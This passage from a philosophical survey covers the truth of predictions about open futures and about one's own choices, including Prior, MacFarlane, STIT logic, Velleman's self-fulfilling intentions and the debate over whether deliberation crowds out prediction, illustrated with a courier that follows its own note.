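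According to MacFarlane, someone on the north road at 10:05 should say that the note was true at 9:00, but someone at 9:00 should not call it true. He thinks each is correct from their own standpoint, and that no neutral standpoint exists for deciding between them. It would therefore be a mistake to say that the note lacks a truth value for an hour and then acquires one.

### "Will" as picking out one history

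These theories treat "will" either as a simple shift forward in time or, in Prior's case, as a claim about every possible future. Cariani and Santorio argue that neither description fits ordinary English.

"Will" behaves in some ways like "must" and "might", which are about possibilities. "John will be in London by now" expresses an inference about the present from evidence, so it would be odd to say while looking at John. "Will" can also pick up a possibility from an earlier sentence. In "The supplies might arrive tomorrow. It will be late in the day", the second sentence concerns only the case in which the supplies arrive. The past tense can't do this, so "The supplies might have arrived yesterday. It was late in the day" sounds wrong.

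On the other hand, "will" doesn't interact with "not" in the way that "must" does. Doubting that Sam will pass his logic exam amounts to believing that he will fail it, but someone can doubt that Sam must pass in order to graduate without believing that he must fail in order to graduate.

Their proposal is that "will" selects one history from those still possible, and describes what happens on it. Cariani (2019), in *Conditionals in Selection Semantics*, states the rule formally. In simplified notation:

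"will P" is true at history w and time t if P is true at σ(f(w), w), at a time after t.

Here f(w) is a set of candidate histories and σ is a function that selects one of them. Robert Stalnaker used such functions to explain conditionals, and his version selects w itself whenever w is among the candidates. On any single history, the courier either goes north or doesn't, so "it will not go north" and "it is not the case that it will go north" always have the same truth value, and future excluded middle holds.

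Cariani and Santorio say that if the future is open, it may be indeterminate which history "will" selects. The courier's note is then true or false, but at 9:00 it is indeterminate which. MacFarlane finds this indeterminacy hard to understand. It must mean more than that several histories are possible, since everyone in the debate accepts that. He thinks that when we say there is no fact about exactly where a heap begins, we are expressing our indecision about where to draw the line. But nobody supposes that we settle which histories could be the actual one by deciding how to use a word. The account therefore seems stronger as a description of English than as an explanation of the future's openness. Linguists and philosophers still dispute whether "will" selects one history or generalizes over many, for example in *Quantifiers for a Modal Future* (2025).

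### How a choice settles the matter

These theories don't distinguish a choice from a coin toss. Prior's reason for his view was about free agents, but his rules refer only to histories, and they make a forecast of rain tomorrow false on the same grounds as the courier's note. Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu add the agent in *Facing the Future* (2001), which sets out a logic of "seeing to it that".

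In this logic, an agent's options at a moment partition the histories through that moment into groups, with each history in exactly one group. If we treat the random courier's draw as its way of choosing, its options at 10:00 divide its ten histories into a northbound group of seven and a southbound group of three. By choosing north, the courier rules out the three southbound histories, but it does not choose among the seven northbound ones, which may differ in ways it doesn't control.

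van Berkel and Lyon (2020), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, write [i]p for "agent i sees to it that p". In a branching tree,

[i]p is true at m on h if p is true at m on every history in the same group as h.

Suppose a flood blocks the north road on two of the seven northbound histories, so the parcel does not reach the mill by 10:40. On each northbound history, the courier sees to it that it takes the north road, because it takes that road on all seven. It does not see to it that the parcel arrives on time, even on the five histories where the parcel does, because its choice does not rule out the flood.

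The logic can therefore distinguish what may happen from what an agent can bring about. Van Berkel and Lyon use ◇ to mean "on some history through this moment", and express possibility as ◇p and ability as ◇[i]p. A lunar eclipse may be possible at a given moment, but the courier has no option that guarantees one. They express refraining as [i]~[i]p, which means that the agent sees to it that it does not see to it that p. For example, the courier refrains from taking the north road by choosing the south road.

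At 10:00 all ten histories still pass through the moment of choice, so it is not yet settled that the courier will be on the north road at 10:05. At any later moment on the north road, only northbound histories remain, so it is settled. On an open-future view, a prediction about a choice becomes true when the choice removes the histories on which the prediction fails.

Rain can settle a weather forecast in the same way, by removing the dry histories. So a prediction about one's own choice and a prediction about the weather have the same status at 9:00, but one of the agent's own options will settle the first. However, the logic doesn't explain what makes an option the agent's own. We could just as well assign the 10:00 draw to the random source inside the courier. The courier would then have a single group containing all ten histories, and the source's draw would settle the prediction. Prior's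 argument needs some account of why a free decision differs from a random event inside the person who decides, and partitioning the histories into the agent's options assumes this difference without explaining it.

### A deterministic courier has no open future

The fixed-rule courier's future is not open under any of these theories. Only one history runs through 9:00, so if its rule and parcel list lead north, "it will go north" is true at 9:00 and "it will go south" is false under every theory in the table. At 10:00 it has only one option, a group containing that single history. In the logic of agency, it sees to it that it goes north, but only in the trivial sense in which it sees to everything else that is bound to happen, and it cannot refrain.

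Giving the courier a pseudo-random number generator would not add a possible history. The generator computes its numbers from a starting number, and once that number is in memory and nothing can alter it, the result is as settled as one computed from a parcel list. Whether more than one history is ever possible is, as MacFarlane says, a question for science and perhaps metaphysics. Anyone who claims that a prediction about a particular person's or program's choice is not yet true or false has to show that the process behind the choice is undetermined.

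### "I was right"

The most familiar objection to open-future views is that people who make correct predictions seem to have been right all along. The dispatcher says at 9:00 that the random courier will go north, the courier goes north, and at 10:05 she says "I was right." In Prior's system she was wrong, because the courier did not go north on some of the histories that were possible at 9:00. The inference from q to P(x)F(x)q (from "it is so" to "it was going to be so") therefore fails.

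Todd admits that this is hard to believe, but he accepts it. He adds that nobody could justifiably demand that the dispatcher take her prediction back, because they would have to prove that there was no brute fact at 9:00 about where the courier would go, which is a claim of speculative metaphysics. He compares his view to that of Trenton Merricks, who holds that there are no composite objects and hence no chairs. If someone says that there are five chairs in the room and we find five groups of atoms arranged as chairs, we think she was right. Todd thinks this shows only that we don't believe Merricks, which Merricks already knows.

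The comparison shows that conflicting with ordinary speech doesn't refute the all-false view, but it gives no reason to accept the conflict when another open-future view avoids it.

MacFarlane originally thought that only relativism could avoid this problem. He later retold it with himself as the forecaster. In this version, he said yesterday that it would be sunny today, and it is. The Director of the Bureau of Quantum Weather Prediction now proves to him that clouds were still possible when he spoke. He sees no reason to withdraw what he said, since he never claimed that sunshine was settled. But if the Director had shown him the same proof yesterday, right after he spoke, MacFarlane would have had to admit that nothing made his claim true rather than false.

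In 2003 MacFarlane took this difference to show that truth depends on the time of assessment. By 2007 he had found that a supervaluationist can explain most of it. Ordinary speakers apply "true" to *what someone said* and rarely to the utterance itself. The dispatcher said that the courier would go north at 10:00. At 10:05 that is so on every history still possible, so by Thomason's rule "what I said was true" is true at 10:05. The only claim the supervaluationist can't make is that the 9:00 utterance was true when the dispatcher made it, and MacFarlane concedes that this technical claim matters little outside philosophy.

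This defense has the odd consequence that at 9:00 the dispatcher can't truly say "what I just said is not true", because that would amount to saying that the courier will not go north. She needs another expression, such as "determinately true", to describe her situation.

People's reactions to such cases also vary. In *MacFarlane on Relative Truth*, Heck (2006) reports being inclined, when imagining an open future, to say that a prediction was not true when the speaker made it but is true now. MacFarlane's ordinary "true" doesn't allow this, because it has no argument place for a time.

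His remaining argument against supervaluations concerns the word "actually". Adding it to the front of a sentence should not change whether one can truly say the sentence. But at 9:00 no single history is the actual one, so for the supervaluationist "it will actually go north" has to mean that the courier goes north on all the histories that pass through the time of speaking. When the courier is on the north road at 10:05, what it said by writing "I will go north" is therefore true, but what it said by writing "I will actually go north" is false, because "actually" still refers to all ten histories. Relativism avoids this result because fewer histories count as the assessor moves forward in time, but this is a narrow advantage to weigh against so large a change in the idea of truth.

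Todd and Brian Rabern have also argued that no open-future view should let us say "I was right" in these cases. Imagine a being that at every moment believes all truths and nothing else. Asked at 9:00 whether it expects the random courier to go north, it says no, and it says no about south too. The courier goes north. Asked at 10:05 whether it had expected this, the being must say yes, because the courier was going to go north and the being always believes every truth. This contradicts what it said at 9:00.

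MacFarlane replies that the being should have kept silent at 9:00. If it isn't settled where the courier will go, it isn't settled what the being believes about it either. Someone who thinks a mind's beliefs at 9:00 can't depend on what happens at 10:00 may instead say that omniscience covers only what is determinate, much as Aquinas said omnipotence covers only what is possible. Todd finds both options implausible. But restricting omniscience seems easier to accept than saying that every prediction of a free choice was false, even when the choice turned out as predicted.

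### "It will not" and "it is not the case that it will"

The all-false view depends on a distinction that English speakers don't seem to make, between "it is not the case that the courier will go north" and "the courier will not go north." A dispatcher who hears the first sentence will take it to mean the second and send the southern parcels down to the loading bay. On Todd's view she has misunderstood, since the first sentence is true at 9:00 just because going north is not settled.

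Todd explains this by comparing "will" to verbs such as "think". "I don't think it's raining" literally reports the absence of a belief, but people hear it as "I think it isn't raining." He also compares "will" statements to conditionals about what would have happened. For example, if nobody offered Curley a bribe and he is free in the relevant sense, many philosophers deny both that he would have taken one and that he would have refused it. Todd argues that anyone who accepts this about "would" has no good reason to insist that one of two opposite "will" statements must be true.

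Linguists have developed the comparison with "think" in a similar way. Bridget Copley proposes that a "will" sentence presupposes that all the relevant futures agree, so people hear "not will" as "will not". Cariani and Santorio think this presupposition is merely stipulated. They also object to every theory on which "will" is about all of a set of futures, because on such theories it is irrational to have any confidence in a prediction when one knows that the futures differ. Todd concedes that he has no full answer to this second objection.

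Wondering raises a related difficulty. If I know that "it will go north" and "it will go south" are both false, what am I wondering about when I wonder which road the courier will take? Todd replies that I shouldn't be wondering, because to wonder is to assume that there is already an answer to discover, which he denies. On his view, there will be nothing to wonder about until tomorrow. He adds that the supervaluationist has the same problem, since it is no easier to wonder whether something is so when one knows that it is neither true nor false. That seems correct, so any open-future view has to revise some of the attitudes people ordinarily take to the future.

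### Asserting what is not true

People assert future contingents all the time, and most philosophers think one should assert only what is true. If no such statement is true beforehand, "I will take the north road" seems improper to assert while the choice is open. MacFarlane admits that this problem is equally serious for those who call the statement false and those who say it lacks a truth value.

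Belnap and his co-authors rely here on their point that later events vindicate or discredit the speaker, a response that *Future Contingents, Indeterminacy and Context* (2015) calls pragmatic. The problem seems worse for relativism. Gareth Evans asked what a speaker could be aiming at if her statement will be correct at some times and not at others. If she aims at truth as assessed from a particular time, her success depends only on that time, and truth is no longer relative.

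MacFarlane responds by describing a version of rock, paper, scissors for several players. "Rock" can beat one opponent and lose to another, so nobody can aim simply to win, yet the game makes sense. He thinks that asserting something commits the speaker to give reasons for it if challenged, and to withdraw it if they can't. Jake can meet any challenge while the ships are fighting by pointing at them, but he has to withdraw his assertion if someone proves to him a day earlier that the battle is not settled.

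This is a strict rule for the random courier, which knows how it works and so can prove, when it writes the note, that its choice is unsettled. By MacFarlane's 2003 standard, it should withdraw "I will take the north road" as soon as anyone objects, although it could defend the same words an hour later if it had gone north. It could write "I will probably take the north road" instead, but both sides would then have to explain how a statement that isn't true can be probable. Todd, by contrast, grants that people constantly assert future contingents and argues that the truth of his view would put little pressure on them to stop.

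Some apparent predictions may instead be reports of plans. Mitchell Green suggested to Todd that a speaker can describe an undetermined event without using "will", as in "There is a sea battle on Thursday, April 21st, 2028." Todd replies that such sentences usually report a plan. "There is a wedding here on the 28th" sounds natural from someone reading a venue's calendar, while "The coin lands heads on the 18th" sounds bizarre, because nobody schedules the result of a toss. Following Copley, he suggests that the calendar sentence presupposes that if the right person plans the event, it will happen. If that presupposition is not true, the sentence is neither true nor false, just as "Jack stopped smoking" is neither true nor false if Jack never smoked. An entry such as "North road at 10:00" in the courier's schedule would then report what the courier has planned and presuppose that the courier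 does what it plans.

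## The view that the agent makes its prediction true by adopting it

A student who says "I am going to fail this exam" may be predicting the result because she has studied too little, or she may be expressing an intention to fail. Elizabeth Anscombe opened her book *Intention* (1957) with this contrast. As Marušić and Schwenkler explain in *Intending is Believing*, Anscombe tells the two apart by asking the student "Why?" If the student is predicting, the question is a request for evidence that she will fail. If she is expressing an intention, it is a request for the point of failing, and she might answer that it will impress somebody she likes. The same fact can serve as either answer. One student may expect to fail because the exam is hard, while another may fail on purpose because it is hard, to prove a point.

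Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, argues that predicting an action never amounts to deciding on it. She imagines neuroscientists who put a chip in a volunteer's brain and tell him that they will make him go for a walk at lunchtime. He believes them, so he predicts that he will walk, but the prediction alone doesn't make him walk. For him to walk intentionally, the scientists must also get him to decide to walk, and he will decide by thinking of a reason to walk, such as the fresh air.

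This makes an intention look quite unlike a belief, so it may not be something that can be true or false. But David Velleman argued in 1989 that an intention is a belief about what one will do, and that it comes true by causing the action.

### Intentions as self-fulfilling beliefs

In his lecture notes *Free Will XV*, Holton states the view that to intend to do something is to believe that one will do it as a result of having that very belief. On this view, the intention is true if one does it and false if one doesn't, like any other belief about the future.

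Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, uses the example of Tamsin to explain how Velleman thinks a belief can move someone to act. Tamsin is wondering whether to go to bed or stay up reading, and has some motivation to do each. Velleman thinks every agent has a standing, perhaps unconscious, desire to know what she is doing as she begins to do it. This desire gives her a reason to do what she expects to do. If Tamsin comes to believe that she will stay up, the extra motivation may be enough to keep her reading, and the same is true if she comes to believe that she will go to bed.

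Velleman adds that Tamsin's belief counts as a decision only if she knows it works this way. So once she forms the belief, she has evidence for it, because she knows that she holds it and that such beliefs come true.

In *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, Antill (2016) counts a belief as self-fulfilling only if what the person believes is true *because* she believes it. The weaker condition "if she believes it, it will be true" is not enough, because a careful observer who believes that it is raining only when it is also meets it, and her belief depends on the rain.

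A courier programmed to follow its note is a simple model of Velleman's agent. It has no desire to know what it is doing, but its program links the prediction in the note to the action, as that desire does in a person.

### What is open at the ice cream counter

Suppose a customer at an ice cream counter is choosing between chocolate and vanilla, and the pistachio has sold out. The table shows what would happen if she formed various beliefs.

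| If she came to believe | What would happen | Her belief would be |
|---|---|---|
| "I will have chocolate" | she would order and get chocolate | true |
| "I will have vanilla" | she would order and get vanilla | true |
| "I will have pistachio" | she would get something else or nothing | false |
| "It will rain at three" | the weather would be the same as it would have been anyway | true or false, depending on the weather |

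The first two rows illustrate what Velleman calls epistemic freedom, the freedom "to affirm any one of several incompatible propositions without risk of being wrong." The customer can't have both only chocolate and only vanilla, but she will be right whichever she believes she will have.

Velleman thinks this freedom is compatible with determinism. Suppose her brain and surroundings at noon make it inevitable that she will come to believe she will have vanilla and then order it. A scientist who knew all this would have to predict vanilla, and if he predicted chocolate without telling her, he would be wrong. Yet if *she* had believed she would have chocolate, she would have had it. The first row of the table is true even though she never forms that belief, just as it can be true that a dry match would have lit if someone had struck it, even though nobody did.

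So the matter is open only in the sense that she could hold either belief without being mistaken. The belief she will form and the flavor she will order are already settled. "She will have chocolate" is already false at noon, although it would have been true if she had believed it.

Velleman makes the same point with an example he adapts from Anscombe. A doctor says where a nurse will take a patient, and the nurse does what the doctor says. The evidence as a whole may prove that she will take the patient to one particular room. But that evidence includes the fact that she follows the doctor's word, which shows that he would also have been right if he had named another room.

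Holton quotes Velleman as saying that the future is epistemically open if the present state of the world and the laws of nature don't necessitate one particular way of describing the future correctly. This definition is easy to misread. If determinism is true, a complete description of the present does imply that the customer will have vanilla, since it implies that she will come to believe she will have it. But it doesn't imply that she would have been wrong to say "chocolate". Velleman thinks people feel free because they confuse being able to say any of several things correctly with being able to do any of several things.

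Epistemic freedom is therefore compatible with both positions on truth described above. In *Epistemic freedom revisited*, Antill (2018) assumes that truth is eternal, and says that a self-fulfilling belief can be eternally true only because somebody will eventually hold it. He adds that someone who thinks future contingents are indeterminate can also distinguish what would be true from what will be true. On an open-future view, forming the belief need not settle what the customer orders, since she may still change her mind. But if the courier cannot depart from its note, writing "north" at 9:00 rules out every history in which it goes south, and the note is then true at 9:00 on any of these views.

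### Is "I will go to the beach" true in a special way?

Some people draw a stronger conclusion. If believing that I will go to the beach this evening means I will go, and not believing it means I won't, it can seem that external reality doesn't settle what I should believe, and so that I can't go by truth in forming the belief.

The simplest answer is that "I will go to the beach" is true if I go and false if I don't, just as "it will rain" is true if it rains, since my going is as much a part of reality as the rain. The belief can turn out false because a storm closes the beach, I catch a cold, or I just don't feel like going when evening comes. I ordinarily believe that I will go because I have decided to, so the belief doesn't have to come first and there is no circularity.

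This answer is right about what it takes for the belief to be true, and Velleman agrees with it. But it doesn't explain how I should form the belief while I am still deciding. Whether it will rain doesn't depend on what I conclude, so I can check the forecast and accept it. Marušić and Schwenkler give the example of Daniel, whose friend asks whether he will be at a wedding because she wants to share a hotel room. She has asked a factual question, but Daniel answers it by considering whether he would enjoy the wedding and how much the trip would cost, not by working out how often he has gone to weddings in the past.

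Marušić and Schwenkler think it is simpler to say that Daniel's decision to go is already a belief that he will go than to say that he first decides and then infers from his decision that he will. They also say that evidence about a matter that is up to the agent can never be conclusive. This seems too strong, because Daniel's sister may have conclusive evidence that he will go if she knows him well enough. But only Daniel can answer her question by making up his mind.

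### Beliefs formed ahead of their evidence

The most serious objection is that the agent lacks evidence for the belief when she forms it. Before the customer decides, she has no more evidence that she will have chocolate than that she will have vanilla. Forming the belief gives her evidence for it, but she can't form it on the basis of evidence that doesn't exist yet. Paul Grice, Rae Langton and Kieran Setiya have argued that knowing a belief would be justified once formed doesn't justify forming it.

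Fernandes adapts a case of Langton's in which Tamsin's son Carlo wonders what Santa will bring him. Every year he gets whatever he comes to believe he will get, within reason, because his mother finds out what he expects and buys it. Carlo has good evidence that if he believes he will get a toy bear, he will get one. But it would be wishful thinking for him to simply start believing it. Fernandes says it would still be wishful thinking if Carlo learned that his mother buys the presents and understood exactly how the process works.

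A 1992 review of Velleman's *Practical Reflection* in the *Philosophical Review* makes a similar objection. The reviewer grants that the belief and its evidence may arrive at the same instant, but argues that forming the belief still comes before the evidence in the order of explanation. Velleman had replied that a speaker can predict something and bring it about with a single utterance, as when a diner tells a waiter "I'll have the salad". The reviewer answers that the diner performs two acts, giving an instruction and then making a prediction that relies on it.

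The reviewer goes further and denies that self-fulfilling beliefs are true or false at all, because a true belief must conform to facts that are already there. This is much less convincing. Antill replies that a belief's correctness must depend on whether the thing believed is true, but the belief may still have caused it to be true. If a teacher's confidence in a pupil helps him pass, she was right that he would pass. When the diner gets her salad, it would be strange to deny that she correctly said what she would get.

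In *Rational Feedback*, Reaber partly defends Velleman on justification. He argues that forbidding people to form such beliefs would gain nothing in truth, accuracy or reliability, since the beliefs come true. He also notes that someone whose confidence in an outcome doesn't match the chance that confidence would produce has to change it to become rational, even if several levels of confidence would match and no evidence favors one of them.

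Reaber's main example is a person whom the king of Mars has captured and made his adviser. Every morning the king sends him the history of a prisoner, finds out how confident he is that the prisoner will die, and arranges for the prisoner to be executed with exactly that probability. If the adviser is 90% confident, the chance of execution is 90%. At first he probably couldn't make his confidence follow his wishes, but after many days he might come to think of himself as deciding each prisoner's fate. Reaber doesn't claim to know whether the adviser would be right, but the example makes it harder to draw an exact line between wishful thinking and deciding.

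### Believing at will

Antill's 2018 paper identifies a difference that the appeal to accuracy leaves out, between being guaranteed a true belief and having found out which belief is true. In ordinary cases, one can't get the first without the second. But suppose a millionaire will give you a million dollars if you come to believe that you will be a millionaire. You can be sure that your belief will be true whichever way you make up your mind. Yet if you ask "Will I be a millionaire?", you want to know whether you will, and you can't learn that from the offer.

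If that is right, self-fulfilment alone gives the customer no more reason to believe "chocolate" than "vanilla". She needs some other reason to choose between them, and it can't be merely that one belief would be more useful to have.

In his 2016 dissertation, Antill distinguishes reasons that show it would be good to *have* a belief from "optimistic" reasons, which show it would be good if the belief were *true*. A reward for believing that one will have chocolate is a reason of the first kind, and the taste of chocolate is one of the second. Antill thinks that when the outcome depends on what a person believes, she can properly use optimistic reasons to decide what is to be true. Marušić and Schwenkler also hold that a person rationally comes to believe she will do something by seeing the action as worthwhile. They say that their view doesn't extend to self-fulfilling beliefs in general,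 because a person who has an intention is committed to making it true.

That restriction matters for children like Carlo. Antill thinks that if a child's belief that she will be fed prompts her parents to feed her, she ought to believe it, because she is hungry. Fernandes thinks Carlo shouldn't form his belief about the bear, although it works in much the same way. Marušić and Schwenkler's restriction seems to better explain why ordering ice cream differs from waiting for Santa, because the customer orders the chocolate herself, whereas Carlo's belief comes true through somebody else's choice.

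People may also be unable to form these beliefs as they please. Fernandes describes Raamy, who is so stubborn that if he believed he would swim in a certain river, he would do it. But the river is full of crocodiles, and he is too frightened even to imagine swimming there. His belief would be self-fulfilling, yet he doesn't feel free to swim. Velleman must therefore add that the agent seems able to form each of the beliefs. Fernandes argues that this makes the explanation circular, because if decisions are beliefs, seeming able to form either belief is just seeming able to make either decision, which epistemic freedom was supposed to explain.

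### Other kinds of epistemic freedom

Fernandes distinguishes Velleman's account from two others that philosophers sometimes conflate with it. James Joyce and Jenann Ismael think a decision is a belief about itself. When the customer believes that she is deciding on chocolate, that belief is her decision, much as saying "I promise" is promising, so she can't be wrong about it. Isaac Levi and Tomis Kapitan don't treat decisions as beliefs. They hold, roughly, that she can see both flavors as open only if she doesn't yet know which she will choose. Joyce uses Velleman's idea to reject this condition.

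The objections about justification and believing at will also apply to Joyce and Ismael, who agree with Velleman that the agent may form a belief whatever her evidence. Fernandes adds another problem. Tamsin's partner tells her that she will go to bed. She believes him because she trusts him, and the belief gives her the extra motivation she needs to go. Her belief is self-fulfilling, and she may know that it is, but she formed it from evidence, as she might form a belief about the weather. If she has epistemic freedom over this belief too, that freedom can't explain what is special about deciding. Velleman could require that a decision arise from the agent's desires, but a desire doesn't justify a belief, so he would no longer be explaining what is special about deciding in terms of justification.

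Fernandes prefers Levi and Kapitan's approach because it avoids these objections. But it helps less with the question of truth, since it explains why the options seem open to the customer and not what makes her prediction true. Fernandes's criticisms also do not refute all of Velleman's view. She accepts that a self-fulfilling belief may be justified once the agent has it, and she does not show that "I will have chocolate" would have been false if the customer had believed it. The weak part of Velleman's view is his further claim that the customer is entitled to form the belief because it would be self-fulfilling, and that this explains why she feels free.

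### When the belief fails to bring about the action

If an intention is a belief, an agent whose intention fails has made a factual error. People don't usually describe a courier that way when it means to take the north road and finds it flooded. If somebody has glued Tamsin to her armchair without her noticing, her belief that she will go to bed is also false. Joyce and Ismael have an advantage here, because she has still decided to go to bed, and a belief about her decision is true even though she never leaves the chair.

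Velleman accepts that such obstacles limit epistemic freedom. If Tamsin knows about the glue, she doesn't believe that expecting to go to bed would get her there, so she isn't free to expect it. The same is true if she knows that she hardly wants to go to bed. Velleman acknowledges the odd consequence that nobody can decide to do what she is already very strongly motivated to do. If a customer loves chocolate so much that she would order it whatever she expected to order, she can't decide on chocolate, although she would surely say that she had.

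People also seem able to intend what they doubt they will do. Michael Bratman describes intending to stop at a bookstore on the way home while suspecting that, once on his bicycle, he will ride past it out of habit. Marušić and Schwenkler reply that beliefs and intentions can both be partial. Someone who intends to go to a party but may stay home hasn't fully made up her mind. Someone who intends to fly to Paris intends to fly unless something like a volcanic eruption prevents it, and she believes only that she will fly unless that happens.

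This works well for the party and the flight, though it means the traveler no longer believes outright that she will fly whatever happens. It is less convincing for the bookstore, because the cyclist may have a firm intention but a weak belief if his only doubt is whether he will remember.

A weak-willed person can fail to do what she expected to do even when nothing prevents her. Hieronymi's example is a parent who thinks it best to let a child cry at night but gives in when the time comes. The parent still believes the reasons to wait are stronger, but doesn't act on them. If she believed that afternoon that she would hold out, her belief was false. If she has given in many times before, she also has little reason to think that such a belief would make itself true, so by Velleman's own test she isn't free to adopt it.

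This is harder when the prediction is made well before the choice. Antill points out that whether a belief is self-fulfilling depends on who holds it and when. A tennis player may win because she is confident during the match, but the same confidence a few hours earlier may make no difference. The desire Velleman describes, to know what one is doing as one begins to do it, also acts at the moment of action, so a belief formed months ahead can help only if the person still has it then. Hieronymi takes a similar lesson from Jean-Paul Sartre's gambler, who treats his decision to stop gambling as if it had settled the future, though he has to decide again each time he passes the tables. The courier that follows its note has less to do, because at 10:00 the word "north" will still be on the note it wrote at 9:00.

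## The view that an agent cannot predict what it is still deciding

Velleman thinks that someone deciding what to do may believe any of several things about her own action before she has evidence for them. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi think that she should not predict her action until she has decided. Levi's slogan for this view is that deliberation crowds out prediction.

An agent can predict her choice without being confident about it. An act credence is the probability she gives to her doing one of the actions she is choosing between. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two claims about act credences. The weak thesis is that an agent who is choosing does not give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1. The strong thesis is that she gives them no probabilities at all. Many philosophers have accepted some form of the weak thesis,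 because it seems odd to keep deciding whether to do something when you are already certain you will. Spohn and Levi defend the strong thesis. Spohn wrote in 1977 that almost everyone would think it absurd for a person to have probabilities for things that he controls and "can actualize as he pleases".

### A limit on belief and not on truth

Spohn and Levi's thesis that an agent cannot predict what it is still deciding is compatible with any view of whether the prediction is true beforehand. If it is already true that a diner choosing between red and white wine will order the red, her husband can correctly predict this, but on their view she can't while she is still deciding. If an open-future view is correct instead, nothing is true yet about which wine she will order, but her husband can still think red 80% likely and she still can't. Levi himself assumes that a prediction has a truth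 value when it expresses full belief, but says in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) that a judgment of probability is neither true nor false.

There are other truths that a person can't rationally believe. For example, "It is raining and I don't believe that it is" may well be true of me, but I can't sensibly believe it. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek calls such cases blindspots, and he thinks an agent's own options are not blindspots for probability.

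The restriction is also temporary. Levi lets the diner have credences in the afternoon about what she will order at dinner, just as she can about what other people will order. While she is choosing, the restriction rules out only a probability for ordering red. She can still be certain that she will order one wine or the other, and she can judge how likely a headache is with each.

### Betting on one's own choice

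Spohn's first argument relies on a common way of measuring belief. If you would pay at most 1.50 for a ticket that pays 5 when it rains, your credence in rain is 1.5/5, or 0.3. Within reason, the size of the prize doesn't change this ratio, so you would pay up to 3 for a ticket that pays 10.

Suppose red wine is worth 10 to the diner and white wine 8, in the same units as the bets, and she is offered a ticket that pays 5 if she orders white. If she buys it at price c and orders white, she ends up with 8 + 5 − c. At any price below 3, this is more than the 10 she would get from red wine, so she gains by buying the ticket and ordering white, whatever she believed beforehand about what she would order. The ratio of this cutoff price to the prize also changes with the size of the prize, which doesn't happen with a bet on rain.

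| Ticket pays | Most she would pay if it is on her ordering white | Price ÷ prize | Most she would pay if it is on rain (credence 0.3) | Price ÷ prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.50 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 18 | 0.9 | 6 | 0.3 |

The prices for white reflect how much more she likes red and how large a bribe it takes to change her mind, not how likely she thought she was to order white.

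Rabinowicz objects that the argument assumes she is certain to order white once she holds the ticket. She can bet on an action without having decided to do it, and she may suspect that she will ask for red out of habit. If q is her credence that she will order white after buying the ticket that pays 5, buying it is worth 10 − c + 3q to her, so she should pay at most 3q. Only someone certain of her own rationality would pay up to 3. But someone who is certain she will choose rationally, and can work out which choice is rational, is certain what she will choose, which the weak thesis rules out.

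Rabinowicz then repairs Spohn's argument so that it only requires the diner to think it likely that she would buy the ticket and order white. The offer itself then raises her probability for white, so it can't be used to measure that probability. He points out that this argument would also rule out credences about later choices, since a ticket bought today on tomorrow's wine gives her a reason to order white tomorrow. One could avoid this by imagining that she forgets each bet as soon as she makes it. That works for tomorrow's dinner, but not when she chooses the wine and the bet together, because she has no time to forget the bet.

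He therefore grants that if credences simply are betting rates, a deliberating agent has none for her options, but he concludes that credences aren't always betting rates. This seems right. Offering her a bet may change her credence, but she can still have had one before the offer, just as water has a temperature before a thermometer warms it.

Rabinowicz describes an arrangement that could in principle measure the diner's credence that she will order white. She agrees to a price for the ticket without knowing whether the other party will make her buy it or sell it. If her credence is 0.3 and the ticket pays 5 if she orders white, a price of 1 gives her an expected loss of 0.50 if she has to sell, and a price of 2 gives her the same expected loss if she has to buy. Only a price of 1.50 avoids an expected loss in both cases. Because she has no idea whether she will be buying or selling, the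 arrangement gives her no new reason to order either wine. Rabinowicz admits that such complete ignorance is rare, and the method also assumes a cautious rule for choosing under uncertainty that Levi does not accept.

The betting argument works better for people who define credence by choices among gambles, as Frank Ramsey did in the 1920s. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, compare Ramsey's agent to someone with a bank of switches, each of which accepts or declines a gamble. We can infer how confident she is about trains, coins and the weather from how she sets the switches. But a gamble on how she will set one of the switches just adds a reward for setting it a certain way, so we can't infer her confidence from it. Ramsey seems to have seen this, since he wrote that a possible action is "something it is within our power to make true or false" and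 not something whose truth we are trying to discover.

### Levi's argument from serious possibility

Levi's own argument also uses bets, but he adds a view about what an option is. He calls something a serious possibility for an agent if it is compatible with everything she fully believes. In his version of the weak thesis, every option she is choosing between must be a serious possibility for her. He again supposes that the diner prefers red, and argues as follows.

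1. Suppose she has credences for her options, and her betting rates measure them.
2. Offer her a ticket that pays 5 if she orders red. She was going to prefer red anyway, so buying the ticket and ordering red leaves her better off at any price below 5 and no worse off at 5. Her betting rate for red is therefore 1.
3. So she is certain that she will order red.
4. So ordering white is not a serious possibility for her, and by the weak thesis it is not one of her options.
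5. The same reasoning removes every option that is worse than the best. The principles of rational choice then never exclude anything, because nothing remains for them to exclude.

Levi rejects the supposition in step 1 because he thinks that principles of choice must sometimes exclude an option. The betting rates would also make strange probabilities. Her rate is 1 for red and, in the table, 0.6 for white when the prize is the same, so she would be certain of ordering red and also 60% confident of ordering white.

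Rabinowicz replies with the example of a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle. He is willing to swerve into the next lane and accelerate, but if he isn't sure he will swerve, he had better not accelerate. Similarly, the diner may be willing to buy the ticket and order red, yet unwilling to pay 5 for the ticket on its own. Levi answers that buying the ticket and ordering red is by assumption one of the diner's options, so she must be certain that she will carry it out if she chooses it. If she considers the ticket by itself, as a bet on something she isn't now deciding, she may have whatever credence she likes.

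Hájek objects to other steps. He argues that rational people needn't be certain that they are rational, and that the evidence rarely entitles them to be. Even someone who is certain that she will choose rationally may need time to find out which choice is rational, and until then several options remain serious possibilities. Hájek says that if Levi has in mind an ideal agent who sees the best option immediately, then deliberation has been crowded out, since she has nothing to deliberate about. He also points out that a person who is certain she will order red is still able to order white. Step 4 holds only because Levi uses "option" to mean something the agent doesn't rule out, rather than anything she is able to do.

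The last point seems especially damaging. In the ordinary sense of "option", the rule "don't order the white" still has a use when the diner is certain that she will follow it. But Levi claims less than his critics sometimes suppose. He says that an agent could coherently have act credences as long as she didn't use them to calculate the value of anything, and that they would then be "a useless epiphenomenon". His case therefore depends a good deal on whether they are useless.

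### Whether act credences do anything

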